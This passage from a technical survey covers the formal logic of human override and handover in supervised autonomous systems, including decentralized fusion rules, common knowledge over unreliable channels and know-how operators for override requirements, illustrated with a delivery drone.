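*Do What You Know* also extends the policy to any number of supervisor automata. In a larger team, the condition for weak off becomes "i knows that if σ is legal, *some* other member knows that it may go ahead". A₁ meets this condition if it knows that either A₂ or A₃ will recognise a legal release, even if it doesn't know which. The team could control fewer plants if the formula instead required A₁ to know that one particular supervisor would recognise a legal release in every case.

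The extension adds a fifth vote, *weak on*, which mirrors weak off:

K_i(dis(σ) → some other member knows ¬σ_E)

A conditional vote to allow an event means "allow it unless another supervisor knows better", and a vote to block the event overrides it. The designer also chooses, separately for each event, what happens if every supervisor abstains.

If both weak conditions hold for the same supervisor automaton, it abstains. Earlier work labelled this vote "don't know", which is misleading here because the automaton knows that others will decide correctly whether or not σ is legal, so its own vote is unnecessary.

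Older, simpler schemes are special cases. If the only votes are off and abstain, and the default is to allow, then at least one supervisor must know ¬σ_E whenever σ is disallowed. This is the single-supervisor permissive rule applied to a team. If the only votes are on and abstain, and the default is to block, the result is the team version of the cautious rule.

Comparing such schemes used to take a separate proof for each pair. Ritsuka and Rudie (2022), in *A Uniform Approach to Compare Architectures in Decentralized Discrete-Event Systems*, replaced these proofs with a single test on graphs. For a given fusion rule, they draw each combination of votes as a node, colour it by the resulting decision, and label the line between any two nodes with the supervisors whose votes differ. One rule can handle every problem that a second rule can if the second rule's graph maps into the first's so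 that each node keeps its colour and any supervisor who votes the same way at two nodes also does so at the two nodes they map to. By this test, a scheme that needs at least one definite vote and allows no conflicting votes is strictly weaker than the rule that any "off" vote blocks the action.

### Information that no single member can use

Weak votes depend on at least one supervisor having definite knowledge in some of the worlds. Suppose the drone serves two landing pads. A₁ knows which pad the drone is over, A₂ knows which pad the load is for, and release is disallowed if the two differ. Together they have all the information they need, but neither supervisor alone ever knows whether release is allowed, so neither can rely on the other and both always abstain.

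A different fusion rule, exclusive-or (XOR), solves this problem. Each supervisor automaton reports its pad as a single bit, and the rule blocks release if the bits differ.

*Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every plant and specification, whether suitable one-bit votes exist under the XOR rule, even with only two agents. *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems* (2022) had already shown that decentralized control in its most general form is undecidable. Yin's result is stronger than earlier ones in which each agent could send its whole history of observations.

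For the rule "any off blocks", by contrast, an algorithm can check whether a solution exists, in time that is polynomial in the number of plant states but exponential in the number of agents. Yin attributes the difference to monotonicity. Under XOR, an extra vote to block can release an event because two votes to block cancel out, which cannot happen under "any off blocks". Human overseers would presumably also find XOR confusing, so there is little reason to want it for override.

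Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems*, drop the assumption that the agents are on the same side. They consider two observers, one of whom tries to infer what the other knows. In their example, a control station messages a robot only when the station knows that the robot has reception, and an intruder can intercept the message only if the intruder knows that the station knows this. On the shortest route, both see the robot cross a bridge, and the intruder can tell that a message is coming. On a longer route, the station still learns that the robot has reception, but the intruder's observations also fit a route on which the station would be unsure, so it cannot intercept the message.

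Their general method for checking such properties takes doubly exponential time, which they reduce to singly exponential time for some types of property. Weak votes require the same kind of knowledge about knowledge, but for cooperation.

### When one of the supervisors is a person

Engineers often use supervisor automata to restrict what people can do, which is the reverse of human override. *Supervisor Synthesis* (2021) describes a movable bridge where a human operator gives the commands and a supervisor automaton blocks mistakes, such as opening the deck before the barriers have closed. *Hybrid Computer-Human Supervision of Discrete Event Systems* (2002) divides control between the human and the computer by switching priority between the events each controls, according to a schedule.

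Suppose that a woman with a headset replaces A₂ in the drone example. Several of the theory's assumptions then become doubtful.

The theory assumes that the human supervisor keeps an exact estimate of the plant's state. This is easy with three possible radio messages, but a plant with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 possible estimates, which is 1,023 for ten states. The theory also assumes that she always votes the same way after the same observations, which a tired person may not do. The model also leaves out time, so her vote is in place before the event can happen, however long she would need to decide.

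A human supervisor can make mistakes, so the plant can reach illegal states, and the argument for leaving those states out of the model no longer applies. A standard supervisor automaton can only prevent events, so modeling a human takeover would require an extension such as the one in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024), where supervisors can also make events happen.

The weak votes are affected most, because they depend on what A₁ knows about *her*. If she misses the word "sheltered" in w3 and does not vote, A₁'s weak off stands and the drone needlessly keeps its load. If she mishears "hold" as "sheltered" in w4, she casts an on vote that beats the weak off, and the load falls on people. A weak off therefore prevents a drop if she doesn't vote, but not if a false belief leads her to vote on.

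A weak on also gives no protection if the human supervisor stays silent because she missed a message. Suppose a crew in the drop area always radios one message or the other, so that w2 cannot occur. When A₁ detects people, it then has grounds for either weak vote, and both lead to the same decisions as long as she never errs. But if she misses "hold" in w4, a weak off still blocks the release, while a weak on lets it through. Ritsuka and Rudie's policy has A₁ abstain in this situation, so if she misses the message, the default determines whether the release goes ahead.

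Many autonomous systems under human supervision work like a weak on, because the machine m goes ahead with control action a unless the person vetoes it. In this theory, that is justified only if

K_m(dis(a) → K_h ¬a_E)

The machine must know that whenever the action is disallowed, the person knows it is not legal. Even then, the system is safe only if she acts on that knowledge in time.

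## Common knowledge between human and machine in handover and override

A machine that acts unless a person vetoes the action depends on what that person knows, so the formula justifying this arrangement nests one knowledge operator inside another. Other requirements need deeper nesting. For example, before a machine gives up control, it may have to know that the human knows it is about to do so. The depth depends on how closely the two have to coordinate, and for some requirements no finite depth is enough.

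### What a group can know

Halpern and Moses distinguish several ways a group can know something. Here the group is the human supervisor h and the machine m.

The group has *distributed knowledge* of p, written D p, if p is true in every world that no member can distinguish from the actual one. Someone who could see everything the members see would then know p. In the example with two landing pads, the supervisor automata have distributed knowledge of whether release is allowed, although neither knows it alone.

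*Mutual knowledge* of p, written E p, means that every member of the group knows p. For h and m, this is K_h p ∧ K_m p. E² p means that everyone knows that everyone knows p, and E^k p is p with E applied k times. The group has *common knowledge* of p, written C p, if E^k p is true for every k.

We can draw the worlds as dots and join two dots with a line whenever at least one member cannot tell them apart. E p is true at a dot if p is true there and at every dot one line away. E^k p requires p to be true at every dot within k lines, and C p requires it at every dot that can be reached by any number of lines. A single reachable world where p is false therefore rules out common knowledge of p, however long the chain leading to it.

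Halpern and Moses also characterise C p without an infinite list, by means of a *fixed point*:

C p ↔ E(p ∧ C p)

C p is thus a solution of the equation X ↔ E(p ∧ X). The equation has other solutions, including a statement that is always false. C p is the greatest solution, meaning it is true wherever any other solution is true.

This leads to an *induction rule*: if p → E p holds at every point of the system, then so does p → C p. Whenever p is true, everyone knows p. Because this holds at every point, everyone also knows that everyone knows p, and so on.

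The fixed point also has the awkward consequence that common knowledge must arise for h and m at the same instant. When p is common knowledge, both know that it is, so neither can reach that state before the other.

### An alert that may get lost

Suppose the drone's people detector never fails, but the supervisor has no display and relies on radio alerts. When the machine detects people in the drop area, it sends her an alert, which may get lost. If the alert arrives, she acknowledges it. If her acknowledgement arrives, the machine acknowledges that, and so on until a message gets lost. The worlds below describe the situation after the exchange stops.

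| World | Drop area | Messages delivered | Who cannot tell it from the next world | Who knows that release is disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | clear | none | human | nobody (release is allowed) |
| w1 | occupied | none | machine | only the machine |
| w2 | occupied | alert | human | both: E |
| w3 | occupied | alert, acknowledgement | machine | both, and both know that both know: E² |
| w4 | occupied | alert and two acknowledgements | human | E³ |

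In w2 the alert has arrived, so the human and the machine both know that release is disallowed. But the machine has received no acknowledgement, so it cannot distinguish w2 from w1, where the alert was lost and the human does not know that release is disallowed. K_m K_h dis(release) is therefore false in w2.

In w3 her acknowledgement has arrived, so K_m K_h dis(release) is true. But she cannot tell w3 from w2, where the machine does not know that she knows, so K_h K_m K_h dis(release) is false in w3. One more message makes that formula true, in w4, but the machine cannot tell w4 from w3, so it does not know this.

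Each delivered message adds exactly one level. After n messages, E^n dis(release) is true and E^(n+1) dis(release) is false, because n + 1 lines lead back to w0, where the area is clear. The chain ends at w0 however many messages get through, so the human and the machine never have common knowledge. From w2 onward, neither considers it possible that the area is clear, and w0 matters only because of what each thinks the other might think.

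A veto does not require common knowledge, because the supervisor can block the release as soon as the alert arrives. The missing levels of knowledge matter when each party's action is safe only if the other acts too.

### The coordinated attack problem

The standard example comes from the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan to attack yet, and they can communicate only by messengers, who may get lost or captured. One night, every messenger gets through. How long will it take the generals to agree on an attack?

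Halpern and Moses show that no protocol lets the two generals attack safely. Suppose one did, and consider the run in which they attack after the fewest delivered messages. At least one message must be delivered in this run, because the generals do not attack without any. The general who sent the last delivered message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it had been lost. The other general would then have to attack too, without having received it. They would thus attack after fewer delivered messages, which contradicts the choice of run.

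They also give a proof in terms of knowledge. The first of its two parts shows that in any correct protocol, the attack is common knowledge whenever it happens. General A's decision depends only on A's local state, so if A attacks at one point, A also attacks at every point that looks the same to A. Because the protocol is correct, B attacks at all those points too, so A knows that both are attacking. The same holds for B. "Both are attacking" therefore implies that everyone knows it, and by the induction rule it also implies that the attack is common knowledge.

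The other part is a theorem about unreliable channels. Communication is *not guaranteed* if it is always possible that no more messages will arrive, and if an agent who hears nothing must consider it possible that its own messages are not arriving either. In such a system, a fact is common knowledge only if it would also have been common knowledge had no message arrived. The proof removes messages one at a time, starting with the last to arrive. At least one agent in the group did not receive that message and so cannot distinguish the run from one in which the message was lost. The same facts are therefore common knowledge in both runs.

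Because the generals would not attack without messages, no exchange of messages over an unreliable channel can get them to attack. Some facts still become common knowledge when the channel is unreliable, but only because they do not depend on it. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

Moses extended this to all simultaneous actions. If two agents must act at the same instant, and one of them may act only when p is true, then p must be common knowledge when they act.

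A reliable channel does not entirely solve the problem. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) describes a channel from Alice to Bob that never loses a message but takes up to ε to deliver it. Alice sends a message that does not mention the time. After ε, she knows that Bob has it. But Bob cannot tell how long ago she sent it, so Alice has to wait another ε before she knows that he knows that she knows. Each further level of knowledge takes another ε, so they never reach common knowledge, even if ε is a nanosecond.

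If the two share a clock and Alice writes the sending time on the message, it becomes common knowledge exactly ε after that time, because the shared clock lets their knowledge change at the same instant. Real clocks never agree perfectly, so strictly speaking no new fact becomes common knowledge in any practical system.

### Weaker substitutes

Halpern and Moses responded by defining forms of common knowledge that practical systems can reach. Each form replaces E in the fixed-point equation with an operator that is easier to satisfy.

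| Form | Replacement for "everyone knows p" | Coordination it supports | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-common | everyone knows p at some moment within an interval of length ε around now | actions at most ε apart | messages that arrive within a known margin |
| eventual | everyone knows p at some time in the run | if one acts, the other does at some time | messages that always arrive, however late |
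| timestamped | everyone knows p when their own clock shows T | actions at T on each clock | a limit on delay and on how far clocks differ |

For example, suppose the drone's clock and the supervisor's differ by at most δ, and every message arrives within ε. The drone sends a message stating the sending time, t, on its own clock. When either party's clock shows t + ε + δ, that party knows that the message has arrived and that the other party will know this when its own clock shows the same time. If the clocks agreed exactly, this would be ordinary common knowledge.

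*Timely Common Knowledge* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2013) goes further by defining a form of common knowledge, also called timely, that allows a separate time limit for each pair of agents. A designer could then require the human to take the controls between one and five seconds before the machine releases them.

None of these helps much if messages can get lost. Halpern and Moses prove that if the generals would not attack without messages, then over such a channel they cannot even guarantee that when one attacks, the other eventually will too. The generals can only make this very likely, for instance by sending several copies of each message.

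### The level each requirement needs

The one-sided stop is the easiest case. The supervisor must know that something is wrong, and the machine must halt when it receives her command. Moses proved that when actions must happen in a fixed order, each agent needs nested knowledge of the condition that triggered the first action. If the supervisor presses stop only when p is true, and the machine halts only after she has pressed it, then the machine must know that she knows p (K_m K_h p) when it halts, and one delivered message is enough to give it that knowledge.

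If the stop command gets lost, acknowledgements let the supervisor find out that the machine is still running, but they do not halt it. A common remedy is for the machine to halt whenever it stops receiving a regular signal from her. This causes some needless halts, but it prevents a broken link from keeping the machine running.

A veto with confirmation needs one more level. Suppose the supervisor vetoes the release, and then wants to send the ground crew under the drone to inspect it. She may send them only if the machine has cancelled the release. By the knowledge of preconditions theorem, she must know that it has. The machine cancels only if it knows that she has vetoed, and she vetoes only if she knows that the release is disallowed. When she sends the crew out, then,

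K_h K_m K_h dis(release)

must be true. (Strictly, the condition is that release was disallowed when she vetoed it, since that stays true if the people below leave.) The veto and the confirmation together provide this. If the confirmation gets lost, she keeps the crew back, which wastes time but harms nobody. If the *veto* gets lost, on the other hand, the drone drops its load. The designer can avoid this by having the machine release only when it receives permission, so that a lost message again leads to waiting.

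A handover is different if the requirement is that exactly one party is in control at every moment. Let ctrl_h and ctrl_m mean that the human or the machine is in control, so that the requirement is

G(ctrl_h ↔ ¬ctrl_m)

Suppose also that each party always knows whether it is in control. When the human is in control, she knows it, and the machine knows that it is not in control. Since the requirement holds in every run, the machine can conclude that the human is in control. So ctrl_h implies E ctrl_h, and by the induction rule it implies C ctrl_h. The same argument works for ctrl_m.

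Every handover would therefore have to create new common knowledge. Over a link that may lose messages, the machine and the human could switch only at times when they would have switched even if no messages arrived, such as a shared-clock time agreed on before the flight. With any uncertainty about timing, strictly speaking, they could not switch at all. No protocol between two separate parties can satisfy the requirement, so the designer has to give something up.

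One option is to allow a gap in control. The machine gives up control first, and the human takes over once she knows that it has. This takes one message, and if the message gets lost, nobody is in control. That may be acceptable for a delivery robot that stands still when nobody is driving it, but not for a drone in the air.

For the drone, allowing an overlap is safer. The human takes the controls first, and the machine releases them only when it knows that she has them. If her message gets lost, both stay in control, so the design needs a rule about whose commands take priority. To limit the length of the gap or overlap, a designer needs guaranteed message delivery within a fixed time, which must include the human's reaction time.

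Alternatively, the designer can fit the drone with a switch that connects the motors either to the autopilot or to the supervisor's controls. Exactly one party is then in control even if messages are lost, but a party may not always know whether it is in control. If the switch moves and the message does not reach the supervisor, she may be flying the drone while believing that the autopilot is. The switch still satisfies the formula above, so the specification needs G(ctrl_h → K_h ctrl_h) as a separate requirement. That requirement can hold only if the switch never gives her control before she knows about it.

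### Displays, procedures and read-backs

Human-factors researchers discuss much of this as *common ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark's term for what the participants in a joint activity share. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) applies the idea to air defence, where an operator and a software agent monitor an airspace together and the operator can override the agent. In its example, the agent sends a friendly aircraft to identify an unknown one, but the operator orders the friendly aircraft to fly a patrol instead.

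She may have a good reason, such as knowing that someone has already targeted track 313, or she may not have noticed the track at all. An alert would help only if she has not noticed it, and the agent cannot tell whether she has without some model of what she knows.

According to earlier work by Clark and Catherine Marshall, which Halpern and Moses discuss, a group can get common knowledge in two ways. Its members can belong to the same community, as when all licensed drivers know what a red light means, or they can be present together when something happens.

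A procedure can be common knowledge without any messages, because in the logic anything true at every point of R is common knowledge from the start. If every supervisor and every drone in R follows the rule "no permission, no release", they have common knowledge of the rule. But this depends on R containing no run in which one of them has an outdated rulebook. Wray and colleagues describe such a case, in which new tactics require operators to ignore aircraft that are not heading for friendly forces, while the agent still follows the old doctrine of identifying every aircraft it can reach.

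Shared displays are meant to create common knowledge, as being present together does. Halpern and Moses point out that if all the processors in a system base their knowledge entirely on one shared memory, distributed, mutual and common knowledge are the same. A screen that both parties always read would have this effect for whatever it shows. But a person can look away. The machine's log records what the screen showed, and unless the machine can also detect that she read it, the machine does not know that she knows p, so K_m K_h p is false.

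How the parties receive information matters as well as its content. If two supervisors each get the same alert privately on a headset, each knows about the danger but not that the other knows. An announcement over a loudspeaker in the room also lets each know that the other has heard it. Halpern and Moses make the same point with a puzzle about muddy children, in which a father announces that at least one child has a muddy forehead. Even if all the children can already see this, the public announcement lets the muddy ones work out that they are muddy, whereas telling each child privately would not.

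Parties can also fail to reach common knowledge even when no message is lost and both know the relevant fact. *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information* (Farestam and Gurov, 2025) describes an alarm clock that does not show whether the alarm is on. It has a reset button, which turns the alarm off, and an on/off button, which toggles it. An AI assistant can read the clock's state but cannot see which button the human presses. In the morning, the human does not know whether the alarm is on.

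Suppose the alarm is on and the operator presses reset. Both she and the AI then know that the alarm is off. But the AI does not know that she knows, because it cannot tell whether she pressed reset or on/off, and pressing on/off would have left her unsure of the result. Pressing reset again resolves this uncertainty but leaves another about what each knows of the other's knowledge. Farestam and Gurov prove that no number of presses gives them common knowledge that the alarm is off. Even a machine with perfect sensors may therefore need to record what its operator did, and the operator may need to see the result.

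In a read-back, the listener repeats an instruction so that the speaker can check it. This catches misheard words, which a bare "received" does not, but it adds no more levels of knowledge than any other acknowledgement. Over a radio that may cut out, an instruction, its read-back and a final "correct" produce E³ but no higher level. Fagin and colleagues count face-to-face and telephone conversations among the standard ways to make an agreement common knowledge, but only by assuming, for simplicity, that both people hear each word at the same instant.

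Wray and colleagues rank two problems as the most pressing for military teams of people and machines: the parties often start with too little in common, and they perceive the situation very differently. They base this ranking on their own experience, conversations with other experts and documents such as procurement requirements, and did not test it in an experiment. As a remedy, they propose that the machine keep three models: what it believes, what its teammate probably believes, and what the two share. In the notation used here, the third model represents the machine's *belief* that something is common knowledge, and that belief may be false.

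In *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents’ Beliefs*, Zhang and Williams (2023) likewise allow for teammates to hold different beliefs about the task. Their agent uses epistemic logic to work out where its teammates' beliefs about the feasible plans differ from its own, then either adapts its actions or communicates to remove the difference.

### Coordinating without infinitely many levels

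One objection is that people hand things over to each other all day without thinking more than two or three levels deep, which is hard to explain if common knowledge is both necessary and impossible.

Common knowledge does not require anyone to think infinitely many thoughts. An analyst ascribes it from local states, and the fixed-point definition describes it as a single state in which everyone knows both p and that they are in that state. Fagin and colleagues add that when each agent has only finitely many possible local states, C p is equivalent to E^k p ("everyone knows" repeated k times) for some large enough k. Common knowledge is just as unattainable over a bad channel in such a system, so the difficulty does not come from requiring infinitely many levels of knowledge.

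They also point out that whether common knowledge arises depends on how finely the model divides time. If the children need 8 to 10 milliseconds to take in what their father says, they have no common knowledge of it in a model with millisecond steps, but they do in a model with one step per question. The coarse model is good enough if the specification also holds in the fine one. "Each child answers correctly" passes this test. For a handover, "exactly one party is in control at every moment" fails it, but "the drone is never without a pilot for more than half a second" may pass.

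Another reply is that most joint action is not simultaneous. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (2023), Friedenberg and Halpern describe a General Y who cannot defeat the enemy alone. She lays traps to delay a retreat, leaves a soldier behind to inform General Z, and moves on. At 11:30 the next morning she hears, falsely, that Z has been captured. At noon Z arrives, hears about the traps and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy from escaping. The generals win together, but they never both believe in the plan at the same time, because Z does not know there is an enemy until noon, and by then Y thinks the plan has failed.

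Y and Z did have the right beliefs when they acted. When Y laid the traps, she believed that Z would believe, when he attacked, that she had laid them, and so on. Friedenberg and Halpern call this *action-stamped common belief* and show that it is in a sense necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. It suits a handover in which the human takes the controls before the machine lets go. Friedenberg and Halpern agree that simultaneous actions still require ordinary common belief.

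*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) changes the definition of common knowledge itself in a similar way. The new definition concerns what the sender knows *as she sends* a message and what the receiver knows *as he receives* it. If a carrier pigeon always arrives and takes between seven and eight hours, the contents of its note are common knowledge in this sense, although the sender and receiver never know this at the same instant.

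They apply this to two generals who want to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive within two hours. The sender can start preparing at once and the receiver can start when the emissary arrives, so both will be ready. Under the traditional definition, the generals would have no common knowledge before sundown, and by then it is too late to prepare.

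The emissary must be certain to arrive. Gonczarowski and Moses note that their version of common knowledge does not arise in the economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, where two players' computers automatically acknowledge each other's messages until one gets lost. The drone's alerts work in the same way, so this version does not arise there either.

People can also act *as if* they had common knowledge. Halpern and Moses call this internally consistent if nobody ever observes anything that contradicts the assumption, and they argue that it is safe under reasonable conditions. Distributed databases do something similar when sites record a transaction at slightly different times, leaving a short "window of vulnerability" during which their records disagree.

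Internally consistent beliefs are not enough for a handover. Suppose the machine releases the controls as soon as it sends "you have control", and expects no reply. If the message is lost, the machine believes the human has taken over, while the human believes the machine is still flying. Neither observes anything that contradicts these beliefs, so they remain internally consistent even though nobody is flying the drone.

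## Turning an override requirement in English into a formula

The formulas so far describe what a supervisor must know to override correctly, and they assume she can stop an action once she knows it is disallowed. By contrast, the takeover requirement that Mavridou and colleagues quote is about ability. The system must give the operator "the capability to override the automation" and take partial or full manual control "to achieve operational goal states", but the requirement does not mention what she must know.

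The requirement comes from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) lists it among general requirements for engineers to adapt to their own systems. Override requirements are rare. When Mavridou and colleagues tried out their taxonomy on a second set of 448 requirements, only four concerned override or shut-down. They call this a genuine specification gap and leave the translation into formulas to future work.

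### Choices that the sentence leaves open

| Phrase | Possible meanings |
|---|---|
| "the operator" | one person, any member of a crew, or the crew acting together |
| "override the automation" | halt the whole machine, or veto a single control action |
| "partial or full manual control" | the human takes over some control actions, or all of them |
| "to achieve operational goal states" | she may override only for this purpose, or she must be able to reach the goal afterwards |
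| (when: not stated) | at any time, only when an action is disallowed, or whenever she thinks it necessary |
| (how fast: not stated) | before the action takes effect, or eventually |
| (what happens next: not stated) | the machine waits for permission, or it may try again at once |

Other requirements in the MITRE guide answer some of these questions, but not consistently. One is that the automation must not hinder an operator who thinks it necessary to exceed normal operating limits. The condition is her judgement, so a formula would need her belief, B_h, where a stricter designer would write dis(a). The guide also tells designers to keep the automation subordinate to the operator at all times, and to consider giving it final authority over some time-critical decisions. No design can do both for the same decision, so the engineer has to choose for each control action.

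For the delivery drone, suppose that one supervisor may veto the release of the load whenever release is disallowed. A first attempt at a formula is

G(dis(release) → can_h(stop the release))

The difficult part is "can".

### Three meanings of "can"

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) was designed for statements about ability. It treats a system as a game in which every agent chooses an action at each step, and the choices together determine the next state. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) explains that ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means the agents in group A have a collective strategy to achieve a goal. With X for "at the next step", ⟨⟨h⟩⟩ X stopped means that the supervisor can ensure the release is stopped at the next step, whatever everyone else does.

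"Everyone else" includes the machine. If her command goes through software that can ignore it, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩ X stopped is false. Only ⟨⟨h, m⟩⟩ X stopped is true, because stopping the release takes both of them. The formula therefore rules out a button that a designer could argue satisfies the English sentence.

A button that always works may not be enough. Suppose the drone has two flight computers, A and B, and only one is active. The console has a stop button for each. The display is red, so the supervisor knows that release is disallowed, but nothing shows her which computer is active. She has time to press only one button.

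| World | Active computer | If she presses A | If she presses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | A | the release stops | the load falls |
| w2 | B | the load falls | the release stops |

"She can stop the release" now has three possible meanings.

| Claim | Formula | True in w1 and w2? |
|---|---|---|
| An action that stops the release exists | S_h stopped | yes |
| She knows that one exists | K_h S_h stopped | yes |
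| She knows which one it is | H_h stopped | no |

S_h p is the one-step case of ATL's operator, the same as ⟨⟨h⟩⟩ X p. H_h is a *know-how* operator. The slides of *2018 KR Tutorial 1* (2018) define S and H side by side, and the definitions show that K_h S_h and H_h differ only in the order of "every" and "some":

- K_h S_h p: for *every* world she cannot distinguish from the actual one, there is *some* action that guarantees p there.
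- H_h p: there is *some* action that guarantees p in *every* world she cannot distinguish from the actual one.

Philosophers call these knowledge *de dicto* and *de re*. In the example, A works in w1 and B works in w2, so K_h S_h stopped is true. No single button works in both worlds, so H_h stopped is false. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (2017) proves that H implies S, because the actual world is among those the agent cannot rule out. The example shows that the converse fails. A capability requirement for a human supervisor should therefore use H, since the console above would pass a requirement written with S.

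The same work proves a rule that suggests a repair. If an agent knows how to make "if p, then q" true, and knows that p will be true whatever anyone does, then she knows how to make q true. The supervisor already knows how to make "if A is active, the release stops" true, by pressing A. If a lamp showed her that A is active and will stay active, she would know how to stop the release.

She may also be able to work this out from the drone's behaviour. If the drone climbs before a release only when computer A is flying it, a supervisor who knows this can infer from the climb that A is flying. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) analyses a card game with the same structure, in which one player can infer another's card from her move only by knowing her strategy. A software update that changes when the drone climbs could take away the supervisor's know-how without changing anything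 on her console.

If "the operator" is a crew, the engineer must also choose between group and individual know-how. Group know-how relies on distributed knowledge, so if one crew member knows which computer is active and another has the buttons, the pair counts as knowing how to stop the release, even if they never speak. If the crew may have no time to talk, the safer requirement is H_1 stopped ∨ H_2 stopped, so that at least one of them can stop the release alone. *Distributed Knowing How* (Liu and Wang, 2025) extends group know-how to plans with several steps and lets subgroups perform joint actions that go beyond what their members can do individually.

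### Plans that nobody could carry out

Longer plans raise a further problem. The first logic to add knowledge to ATL, called ATEL, counted any function from states to actions as a strategy. *Constructive Knowledge* gives the example of a robber who does not know the code of a bank vault. A function that maps each possible code to the action of typing it opens the vault every time, so under ATEL the robber has a strategy. In the drone example, a similar function is "press the button of whichever computer is active".

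The usual remedy is to allow only *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same action in situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Formally, if σ is h's strategy and g and g′ are two histories, then

g ~_h g′ implies σ(g) = σ(g′)

This rules out the robber's function. It also matches the earlier assumption that a supervisor's choice depends only on her local state.

Uniformity alone is still too weak a requirement. "Always press A" is a uniform strategy, and it stops the release in w1. If a logic requires only a uniform strategy that works from the actual state, the supervisor counts as capable in w1, though she would succeed only by luck. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) calls this requirement weak uniformity. Strong uniformity requires the strategy to work from every state the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, which corresponds to know-how. *Dealing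 with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) likewise distinguishes three versions of ATL, which require that a uniform strategy exists, that the players know one exists, or that they know which one it is. The same ATL formula can have any of these meanings, so an engineer has to find out which one a verification tool uses.

The modeller should also keep the action "press B" available when button B is broken, but give it no effect. Otherwise, the supervisor could discover the fault simply by considering her options. This follows the common condition, which Ågotnes discusses in *Action and knowledge in alternating-time temporal logic*, that an agent should have the same actions available in states she cannot tell apart.

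### Adding a deadline

The supervisor needs less knowledge when she has more time. If she has time for two presses and a wrong press does no harm, she can press A and then B, which stops the release in both worlds. If F≤d means "within d steps", then H_h F≤1 stopped is false and H_h F≤2 stopped is true.

This plan requires her to remember the first press. Some versions of ATL, including the one in *A Backward-traversal-based Approach for Symbolic Model Checking of Uniform Strategies* (2017), allow only memoryless strategies, in which the choice depends only on the current state. If the console looks the same after the first press, a memoryless uniform strategy makes her press A again.

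For a real system, the engineer needs d in seconds. Some of the best evidence comes from cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking.

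An earlier analysis found that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. In reports from four manufacturers on real cars, the average was only 1.14 seconds. Traffic and distraction both affect takeover time. In one study of young drivers, the mean rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

An average is a poor choice for d, because the distributions have a long tail of slow drivers. The driver also needs time to act effectively after first touching the wheel. The studies in the review suggest time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues found that, in ten of these studies, the takeover typically took 2.65 seconds and the suggested budget was on average 6.00 seconds longer. That makes a budget of about 8.7 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels almost 300 metres.

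If the time budget is very long, drivers may mistake an early takeover request for a false alarm. They also tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. In one experiment, the mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds with a budget of 3 seconds and 3.47 seconds with a budget of 11. The engineer cannot measure takeover time once and add an arbitrary margin, because the margin changes the takeover time. Liang and colleagues recommend budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet established how large the margin should be.

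All these times are measured from the moment the car asks for help. A supervisor who gets no such signal and has to notice a disallowed action herself will need longer. The drone's d has to include the time she takes to notice the red display, decide and press the button, plus the time to transmit the command. K_h leaves out all these delays because it treats whatever is in her local state as known immediately.

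Let pending(a) mean that the machine will perform control action a in exactly d seconds unless someone stops it. The requirement becomes

G((pending(a) ∧ dis(a)) → (K_h dis(a) ∧ H_h F≤d stopped(a)))

The condition K_h dis(a) has no counterpart in the English sentence. Without it, the formula would hold even for a supervisor who knows which button to press but has no reason to press it.

The machine must also never perform action a without d seconds of warning. If it did, pending(a) would never be true and the formula would hold trivially. People can still walk into the drop area during the last second, when it is too late for a human veto. The engineer can leave those cases to the machine, or forbid release whenever somebody could reach the area within d seconds.

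Ideally, the supervisor can see how much time she has left. McDermott and colleagues describe a display that shows this for a system where the machine takes over from the human. The system automatically pulls up an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. Beforehand, it shows the pilot two chevrons that move closer together and touch at the last moment when the manoeuvre is still possible.

### Overrides that are themselves disallowed

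Mavridou and colleagues add that an override or shut-down must avoid inadvertent harm to crew and vehicle. The formula above does not ensure this. Suppose the supervisor's only way to stop the release is a switch that cuts the drone's motors. She knows how to stop the load from falling on the people below, but using the switch will make the drone fall on them.

An engineer might try to fix this by adding a separate requirement that she knows how to keep the drone in the air. She does know how: by leaving the switch alone. Both requirements hold, yet she cannot do both things at once. In general,

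H_h p ∧ H_h q does not imply H_h(p ∧ q)

because the action that guarantees p may differ from the one that guarantees q. The safety condition therefore has to go inside the same know-how operator as the stop. Let *safe* mean that the system is in none of the hazardous states from the hazard analysis, and let p U≤d q mean that q becomes true within d seconds and p is true until then. The requirement is now

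G((pending(a) ∧ dis(a)) → (K_h dis(a) ∧ H_h(safe U≤d (safe ∧ stopped(a)))))

The drone fails this requirement with only the motor switch, but it can pass with a button that cancels the release and leaves the drone hovering.

The formula ends at the moment the release stops, so the machine could try again a second later. To prevent this, the engineer can add

G(stopped(a) → (¬does_m(a) W permit_h(a)))

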